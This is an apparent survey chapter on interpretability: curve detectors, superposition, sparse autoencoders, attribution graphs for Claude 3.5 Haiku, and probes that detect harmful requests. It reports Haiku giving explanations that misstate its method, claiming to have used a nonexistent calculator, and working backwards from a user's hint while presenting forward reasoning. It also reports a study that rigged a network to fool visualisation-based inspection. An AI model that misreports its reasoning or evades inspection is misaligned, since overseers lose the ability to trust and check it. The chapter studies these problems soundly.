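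The X-ray cue may not belong in this second group. Gichoya and colleagues could not trace it to any one part of the picture, but a cue spread over the whole picture can still be simple. If the nine parts of the X-ray held different information, combining networks with the AUCs that Banerjee and colleagues report for single parts should give an AUC above 0.99, assuming bell-shaped scores. The whole picture gave about 0.94, so the parts seem to repeat much of the same information, as they would if the cue were an overall shift in the shades of grey. Burns's result with grey levels also suggests such a shift, which could well have a short description, such as a machine setting or the density of some tissue.

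Researchers could find out how much of the retinal cue is still unknown by selecting men and women whose eyes match on all five of Delavari's measurements and running the network on their retinal photographs. If its AUC fell close to 0.5, the five measurements would cover nearly everything the network uses. If its AUC stayed close to 0.97, most of the cue would still be unknown. The unknown part could be another overlooked property or a pattern too diffuse to describe.

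## Image networks taken apart: curve detectors and learned features

Measurements such as vessel length can explain a network only if somebody thinks of the right ones. Another approach is to examine the network's hidden units without deciding beforehand what they should respond to. Frosst and Hinton had advised against this because units in the middle layers are so hard to describe on their own. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Zoom In*. After thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they believed that a typical unit responds to something people can understand. When a single unit does not, a combination of several sometimes does.

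They also believed that people can interpret the weights between such units. They called a group of connected units, together with those weights, a circuit. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so claims about circuits are easy to test. However, each claim covers only a tiny part of the network.

### Drawing a picture for a unit

The best-known tool for this work is feature visualisation, which produces a picture that activates one unit as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise and calculates the gradient of the unit's output with respect to every pixel, as gradient maps do for a class score. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats both steps many times.

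Without further measures, the result is often a pattern that means nothing to people, similar to the invisible changes in adversarial examples. Researchers therefore randomly shift and rotate the picture between steps, which favours patterns that still excite the unit afterwards.

Everything in the finished visualisation is there because it raised the unit's output, whereas a photograph that strongly activates the unit may also contain things that didn't. For example, the visualisation of one unit in InceptionV1 shows a curve and no clock, although many of the photographs that activate the unit most are of clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector.

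### Ten units that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves in one orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's response faded as the next one's grew. Together the ten cover most orientations, and units that respond to two orientations help fill the gaps. InceptionV1 learned to detect curves although it was trained only to name the objects in photographs.

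The researchers also drew curves so that they could vary one property at a time. Simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and curves with a wide range of radii produced responses. The units responded less to angles than to curves, but the response grew as the corner became rounder.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the units, number 379, had responded to them. The pictures that drew strong responses generally contained curves. But this unit responds in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the pictures that drew weak responses contained no obvious curve. To weigh rare strong responses against common weak ones, the researchers multiplied the strength of each response by how often it occurs. A response of 500 that occurs once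 in 1,000 cases then counts as much as a response of 5 that occurs once in ten. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noise. Their main evidence is visualisations of what caused the weak responses, many of which show faint curves that Cammarata had missed. However, they made these visualisations from the units in the previous layer, weighted by their influence on unit 379. The most influential of those units also respond to lines and curves, so the visualisations might show faint curves even if the photograph contains none.

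The units are also fragile. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve sometimes shift their response by several standard deviations. "This unit responds to curves in this orientation" is therefore a good description on average, but it fails to predict the effect of some very small changes, which may be the same kind that Ilyas and colleagues exploited.

### From lines to curves

The weights show how the network builds a curve detector. Units in an earlier layer respond to lines and to cruder curves, and some of the cruder curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. Each earlier unit connects to the curve detector in layer 3b through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the picture. When the two units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. When they respond most strongly to opposite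 orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

A simplified detector for an arch, with made-up weights, shows why this works. It covers five positions along the arch. At each position, an early unit for the matching orientation adds 1 to the total, and an early unit for the opposite orientation subtracts 1. The detector then adds a constant of −3 and outputs zero if the result is negative.

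- A complete arch gives 5 − 3 = 2.
- An arch with one position hidden gives 4 − 3 = 1, a weaker response.
- A straight line that touches the arch at one position gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the output is zero.
- A curve that faces the opposite way gives at best −5 − 3 = −8, and the output is again zero.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they had understood the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by setting the weights of a small network by hand, using what they had learned from the trained one. They showed both networks the same drawn curves, and the handwritten units responded much as the trained ones did over a range of radii and orientations.

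Reproducing curve detectors with handwritten weights is harder than achieving high fidelity on a test set, because the person setting the weights has to know what each one is for. An algorithm like TREPAN can grow a tree from a network's answers without anyone understanding the network. But a comparison on drawn curves doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the handwritten units in place of its own. Olah and colleagues also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors.

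The bigger worry is how much effort the work takes. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They reply that the basics were clear at first glance and only the details took so long. The basics may be enough for a rough catalogue of units, but it took the detailed work to find the 45% and the fragility.

### Units with several meanings

Some units don't have a single meaning. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they don't, because the visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal separately.

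Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A large weight might mean that wheels are evidence for a car, but the same weight also links whiskers to cars and wheels to cats.

The network can form units that respond to both cats and cars even when it can tell the two apart. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds only to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. The researchers call this superposition and think it saves units. A photograph rarely shows a car and a dog in the same place, so later layers can usually tell which of the two a shared unit is responding to.

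### Three features in two units

A small calculation shows how two units can hold three features. Suppose the units can take negative as well as positive values, and the network represents each feature by a pair of values:

- car: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fish: (−0.5, −0.87)

These pairs, drawn as arrows from the centre of a circle, point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. If a picture contains more than one of the things, their pairs are added together. A later unit measures how much "car" there is by multiplying each of the two values by the corresponding value for "car" and adding the results. The same calculation works for "dog" and "fish".

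| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Car reading | Dog reading | Fish reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fish | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Car and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Car, dog and fish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the picture contains only one thing, the later units recover it perfectly by setting negative readings to zero. With two, both readings fall to half their proper strength. With all three, the pairs cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

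Neither unit in this example matches a concept we can name. Unit 1 is at −0.5 for both dogs and fish, and a person who studied it alone would find no reason for the network to group them. The features are clear, but each one is a direction in the space of both units. Larger layers can represent far more features this way. A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but, as Olah and colleagues note, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

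A unit may therefore be hard to name because it represents several features. Townsend and colleagues could find no better label for one filter than "TreesMisc", possibly because the network had no describable feature there or because several features shared the filter.

### Visualisations can mislead

How far can one trust the pictures themselves? Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its visualisations became false while its answers to photographs stayed nearly the same. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They trained an extra unit, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic pictures that arise during visualisation. Three more units complete the circuit:

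B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, say 1,000. For a photograph of feathers with F at 30 and D at 2, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 30, and A responds as F does. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A responds as D does. The visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When the researchers falsified the visualisation of every unit in the last layer this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of a different network almost identical, without reducing accuracy.

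Such sabotage is mainly a concern for an inspector who doesn't trust the network's maker, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They ran the network on the visualisation for a class and compared the activity in each layer with the activity for real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity to photographs of the same class was about as low as the similarity to photographs of unrelated classes. It rose only towards the end. The network apparently processes a visualisation for "cat" differently from a photograph of a cat, though both excite the "cat" output.

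They also proved that knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least is not enough to predict its response to others. This holds even for very simple units. Take two that each have two inputs between 0 and 1:

- unit P outputs 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂
- unit Q outputs 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂

P and Q both reach their maximum of 1 when x₁ and x₂ are 1, and their minimum of 0 when x₁ and x₂ are 0, so their visualisations are identical. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, P outputs 0.9 and Q outputs 0.1.

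The objection is serious for anyone who relies on visualisations alone. It is weaker against the work on curves, which also used photographs, drawings and the weights. In addition, the test on the unaltered network examined visualisations of the last layer, not of layer 3b. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualisations to form ideas about a unit, then confirming those ideas with other methods.

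### Newer networks are no easier to read

InceptionV1 is a small network from 2014. There was some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, because with more units they might need less superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The smallest, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million weights and constants, and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million.

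More than 1,900 people took part online. For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that excite it strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units.

When the example pictures were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks beat InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Synthetic visualisations helped people less than photographs did for all nine networks. This included one trained to resist small changes to its input, which had the clearest visualisations among the newer networks.

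Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because they chose between two photographs that were among those that excite the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. A vague impression such as "something furry" is often enough to choose correctly. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply. Participants also judged only single units, so the experiment doesn't show whether combinations of units would be easier to understand.

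### Unmixing the features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for those combinations, and these tools have changed the field more than anything else since the work on curves. As in *Discover-then-Name*, each autoencoder rewrites one layer's activity using a few features from a long list it has learned.

Let x be the list of values in the layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature on the list:

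z = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the layer from these strengths:

x̂ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of W₂ is one feature, that is, one direction in the space of the layer's units. In the standard version, training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the layer and its copy. The second part is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features in use. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

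The two units that hold "car", "dog" and "fish" show what the penalty does. Suppose the decoder has learned these three directions, λ is 0.1, and the units are at (1, 0). A strength of 1 for "car" and 0 for the rest rebuilds this exactly, with a loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So do strengths of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out, but the loss is then 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. The penalty favours the description that mentions only the car. (It also weakens the features slightly. The lowest loss comes at a strength of 0.95 for "car", where a small reconstruction error buys a smaller penalty.)

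The same arithmetic shows why the learned features need not match people's concepts. A picture with a car and a dog puts the units at (0.5, 0.87), and describing it with two features incurs a penalty of 0.2. If the decoder had a fourth feature, "car with dog", pointing in exactly this direction, the penalty would be 0.1. So if cars and dogs often appear together, training will tend to produce the combined feature, even though the network in this example represents the two separately.

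Other versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

### Features in newer image networks

Training sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 revealed more curve detectors, some of which fill gaps in the original family. Most recent work studies vision transformers instead. These networks cut a photograph into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists, partly through a step called attention, which moves information between patches.

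In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the lists after each layer of three such networks. The one they call ViT had learned from labelled photographs, CLIP from matching photographs with captions, and DINOv2 from photographs without labels. The autoencoders the researchers kept reproduced more than 85% of the variation in each layer.

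They then rated features and ordinary units as interpretable, perhaps interpretable, or not interpretable, without knowing which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the units in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret and had features for things like the narrow space between two objects.

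The researchers also described a sample of 200 features per layer by hand, or about 6,600 in all. One feature they mention from layer 9 of ViT is numbered 2,729, so the 200 they described from that layer are at most about 7% of its features.

The names of some of these features can be misleading. One in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies neatly within a patch, so moving the photograph a few pixels can switch it off. Olah and colleagues suspected that different networks learn similar features, but had only anecdotal evidence. Kim and colleagues supported this claim by finding curve detectors in ViT that together cover all orientations. They traced one of them back through simpler curves and lines to contrasts in colour, much as in InceptionV1.

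*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features from DINOv2 remained competitive on photographs unlike those in the training set, so rewriting the network's activations as sparse features keeps much of the information a classifier needs. Earlier researchers had hoped to find features in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its description in words, but *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that most features they found in the space shared by pictures and text responded to only one of the two. *Sparse CLIP* instead trains CLIP with sparse features from the start. The resulting features work across pictures and text, and performance is competitive, but like a concept bottleneck, this method produces a new network without explaining the old one.

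### Can anyone predict what a feature will do?

A person may find a feature interpretable and still be unable to predict when it will respond. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) measured automatically how well an interpretation predicts a feature's responses. They divided each photograph into 16 squares and had one program describe each square. They gave a language model the descriptions of five photographs that strongly excite a feature, along with the strength of the response in each square, and had it propose what the feature stands for. The model then used this interpretation to predict the responses to ten other photographs. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

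They tested three types of autoencoder on DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP (a network similar to CLIP), using three sets of photographs. The table gives the range over these nine combinations.

| Type of autoencoder | Features in use at a time | Variation reproduced | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

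Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is still missing. It needed by far the fewest features and had the highest scores, but even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a feature's responses. The copies of the layer's activity were nearly perfect throughout, but reproducing 99% of that activity is little evidence that anyone can understand the features used to do it.

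The test may partly explain the low scores, because descriptions of small squares leave out a lot and the guesses tended to be generic. In a survey, 16 people worked from the pictures. Their scores for single photographs correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and 14 usable photographs. People scored lower than the language model on both features.

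The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues, who used TopK autoencoders and found their features readable. The settings probably differ, since a TopK autoencoder that keeps a fifth of its features is hardly sparse. The two studies also set different tasks, and it is easier to see what the patches that most activate a feature have in common than to predict how strongly the feature will respond to a new patch. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their own score with several common measures of quality and found that most of the measures barely agreed with it or with one another, so there is no accepted figure for the share of features that people can name.

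There is also no settled figure for stability, the share of features that return when the same autoencoder is trained again from different random weights. If retraining produces a different list, the features partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the network. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the features fragile or unreliable, but they did not measure how many return after retraining. The example of the car and the dog suggests that some will not, because different lists can describe the same activity about equally well.

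### One photograph of an apple

Explaining a single answer requires knowing which features mattered and how earlier ones led to later ones. Kim and colleagues estimate this from gradients. They start with the features in the last layer that contribute most to the answer, then find the features in the previous layer that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

For a photograph that ViT recognised as a Granny Smith apple, they kept three features per layer. Up to layer 5, these mostly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and dominates the answer from there on.

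To check such accounts, they switched features off by setting them to their usual level. Suppose the score for "Granny Smith" is 12 points above the average class with no features switched off, 2 points above with all of them off, and 11 points above with all but the selected features off. The selected features then account for (11 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 90% of the difference, and this share is called their faithfulness. A second measure, causality, is how much the selected features in later layers weaken when those in an earlier layer are switched off. The figures below are averages over 1,500 photographs and selections of many sizes.

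| Measure | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, selected single units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality, selected features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

An account of this kind can therefore cover most of the score for one class in one photograph, and it does so much better when built from features than from units. It covers far less of how the network arrives at the score. Switching off the selected features in one layer weakens the selected features in later layers by only about half, and switching off random features weakens them by a third, so much of the influence on the later features must come from features outside the account. The high faithfulness figure also combines selections of all sizes.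 A selection small enough for a person to read, such as three features per layer, is presumably less faithful than one with a hundred per layer, which would be too many to read.

The method skips the attention step and averages each feature over all the patches, so its explanation leaves out how "green" and "round" become "Granny Smith" and whether they have to occur in the same place. The explanation also includes the autoencoders' errors as unnamed items. Faithfulness, like the fidelity of rules about filters, does not test whether the names are correct.

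The account does support some predictions about the effects of a change. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, which a network can use as a shortcut for recognising the class. Kim and colleagues found a graffiti feature in ViT's account of one such photograph. They also found shortcut features for six other classes with known shortcuts, then switched off the feature behind each shortcut. This made the network better at telling photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the shortcut. It raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 85%. A method that analyses all the training photographs of each class reached an AUC of 0.917. In all seven classes, however, the researchers knew from earlier work that a shortcut existed.

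## A language model doing addition: tracing the next word

A network can be hard to explain even when its inputs are readable. People can understand every word that goes into a language model and every word that comes out, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Yet Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

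In two papers from March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example is the sum 36 + 59. The model answers correctly, but its method differs from the one it describes when someone asks how it got the answer.

### Why rules about words fail

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

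An if-then rule about tokens, such as "if the text ends in 'the capital of France is', the next token is 'Paris'", is easy to understand but covers very few texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

A rule that covers many texts has to leave out most of their tokens, so it can miss context that changes the correct next token. Unlike position −12 in the aligned promoter sequences, the twelfth token of a text has no fixed role. The same token can also have different meanings. For example, "36" may be a number to add, a person's age or the volume number of a journal. After "4 + 5 =", the next token should be 9. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 27 when the prompt was a line of code containing "(4 + 5) * 3". A rule that outputs 9 after "4 + 5" therefore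 needs exceptions for multiplication, subtraction and so on.

A short description of the model's behavior on addition is that it outputs the sum of the two numbers. This is as good as the line of trigonometry for Thrun's robot arm, and a reader can use it to predict what happens if 59 becomes 60. But it would be equally true of a pocket calculator, so it doesn't explain how the network finds the sum or which sums it might get wrong. Nobody has a formula like this for most of what a language model does, such as choosing the next word of an essay.

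### A substitute with readable parts

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like the newer image networks, but it keeps a list of numbers for each token instead of each patch. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of hidden units then processes each token's list separately. Each hidden unit typically responds to several unrelated things, as some do in InceptionV1, so naming the units one by one would explain little.

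In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the blocks of hidden units with something more readable. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own block and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active per token.

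The substitute has a reconstruction error of 21.7% by the researchers' measure. They also tested how often a substitute predicts the same next token as the original. For this test they used a smaller model with 18 layers, and texts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. The predictions matched in 50% of cases. This match rate is a form of fidelity, and it is much lower than TREPAN's on DNA, although a language model chooses among thousands of tokens instead of two classes.

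To study a single text, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute by adding the difference between each block's real output and the substitute's copy of it. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These patterns determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output for that text. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

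With so much held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, leading from the tokens of the text to the predicted token. The corrections also appear as points, but they have no arrows leading in, only arrows leading out, and nobody can interpret them.

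Even a short text can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the parts that most influence the prediction. The table shows how much is lost when the program does this for a text that ends in an acronym. Completeness is an estimate of how much of the influence on the important points comes from features still in the graph.

| Points kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
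| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues normally use the setting that keeps 55 points in this example. They then group the remaining features by hand. In another acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers group them because only the initial D matters for the acronym.

### Two paths to 95

To find out what the addition features respond to, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activity. The record shows how each feature responds to every one of these problems. Such a complete record would be impossible for a feature that responds to, say, polite refusals.

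In the graph for 36 + 59, two main paths run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for this pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

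Another path has intermediate precision. Near the end of the network, the paths combine to give 95. The size estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate that is off by less than 5 identifies the right one. For example, an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85.

The network needs a separate feature for the pair 6 and 9 because, as Ameisen and colleagues show, it cannot go from the two numbers to their sum in a single step. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature that detects a sum of 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Let p₁ and p₂ be what the first number contributes when it is 1 or 2, and q₃ and q₄ what the second contributes when it is 3 or 4. Then p₁ + q₄ and p₂ + q₃ both exceed the threshold, so the four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. But p₁ + q₃ and p₂ + q₄ use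 the same four contributions, so at least one of these sums also exceeds the threshold, and the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

A feature for one pair of digits avoids this problem because it becomes active only when both digits are present. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then become active if any of the ten suitable pairs is present, from 0 and 5 to 9 and 6. In the terms of the DNA work, the network first applies 2-of-2 rules and then a 1-of-10 rule. Rules of this old form can therefore describe part of a modern language model, if someone has found the right features to put into them.

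Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same addition features as before. The reply is right that the network uses what it has memorised about 6 and 9, but the graph shows no carrying and no separate sum of the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but did not learn to add that way. Its reply describes the method people usually use. A program that carried the 1 would agree with the model on every sum the model gets right, so a fidelity test would never reveal that the description is wrong.

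### Suppressing a digit

The graph describes the corrected substitute, so conclusions drawn from it about Haiku need to be tested on Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues set a group of features to the negative of their usual values and recorded how later features and the answer changed.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. This supports the claim that the two paths are separate. In the schoolbook method, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so disturbing the ones should disturb the tens too.

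The answer 98 ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. So the graph correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to.

A test on a different kind of text worked better. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some lists of scientific references, just before the year of publication, where a reader would hardly expect addition. In one list, Haiku had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

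The method also works on factual recall. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to Austin, though Dallas also links directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A person who knew only the features' labels could have predicted this, so the graph meets the test that rules about filters and pixels often failed.

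These tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features by large amounts and choose the range of layers where the effect is greatest. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another and the measured effects. When they made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

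### Where the tracing breaks down

Lindsey and colleagues write that they get satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those examples they have found only a small part of what the model does.

Much of what the graphs leave out happens in the attention steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph for this answer is accurate but almost useless. It traces the answer to features that respond to the token after "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Information about the correct answer affects which tokens the model attends to, and the method takes the attention patterns as given.

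The corrections can also hide all the steps that researchers want to trace. In one test, a user scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for a program to steal passwords, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the points for the user's words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Features are often narrower than their names. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" covers only some of the cases in which the model outputs that word. Larger transcoders leave out less of the computation, but their features tended to be even narrower, and there are more of them to group by hand.

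Feature labels can also be wrong, even for addition. Before the researchers recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums, they labelled features by looking at ordinary texts, and they mislabelled a feature for the digits 6 and 9 as representing a sum ending in 5. Most topics have no complete list of cases that could reveal such a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the labelling must be for dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal.

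Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

### A simpler detector that works better

The graphs depend on features learned without labels. If those features capture what a network represents, they should also be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to use the activity inside Gemma 2, one of Google's models, to detect harmful requests.

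They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the values in a layer. Training sets the probe's weights using requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Some harmful requests included tricks to get a model to comply, such as asking it to play a role. Some harmless requests quoted a harmful text but only asked for something like its word count. The researchers tested the detectors on tricks and data sets left out of training.

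The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of requests. A single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could separate them and did well on similar requests, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the layer, made using all its features, also did worse than one trained on the layer itself, so the copy had lost some of the relevant information. If the network uses that information, an explanation built from the features will leave it out.

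Because of this and similar work, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also doubt that related tools such as transcoders will transform the field soon. They still found the autoencoders useful for exploring data. For example, they used the features to find that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as a bracket at the end. A probe could have learned to detect these differences instead of harmfulness.

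*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists earlier successes, including one in which features helped remove bias from a classifier, but notes that each comes from a single example and that not all had strong comparisons. In its own tests, the paper found that adding the features to simpler detectors gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find the same accidental patterns in the data.

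A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* replied that such results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features. The features may faithfully reflect the network's own categories, which may not include "harmful request". The commenter also thought it unfair to use the same layer for every task, since a concept may be easier to express in a few features at some layers than at others. But the commenter had hoped the tools would be more widely useful, and saw the results as evidence against them.

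This reply has some force when the goal is explanation. A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, and it doesn't show that the network uses the information, as with race in the X-ray network trained to detect disease. The features are meant to do more, by revealing what the network represents without anyone naming it first. This is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. They may do better on real networks, but the result makes it risky to assume that the features they learn are the network's own.

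### When the model writes out its reasoning

A language model can offer one kind of explanation that an image network can't, by writing down its reasoning. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought. The model reads these steps as it continues writing, so they can affect the answer. Haiku's account of 36 + 59 could not have done so because it came after the answer. However, a chain of thought may not affect the answer, and it may leave out some of the model's reasoning.

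Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Haiku wrote with what it computed. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that Haiku did work from the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it guessed, but they can't rule out a calculation that their method misses.

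They then asked Haiku to multiply the same cosine by 5, and told it that a person had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from dividing the suggested 4 by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hint but written the steps as if it had worked forwards. The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so a reader might well have accepted 0.8 as a rough calculation.

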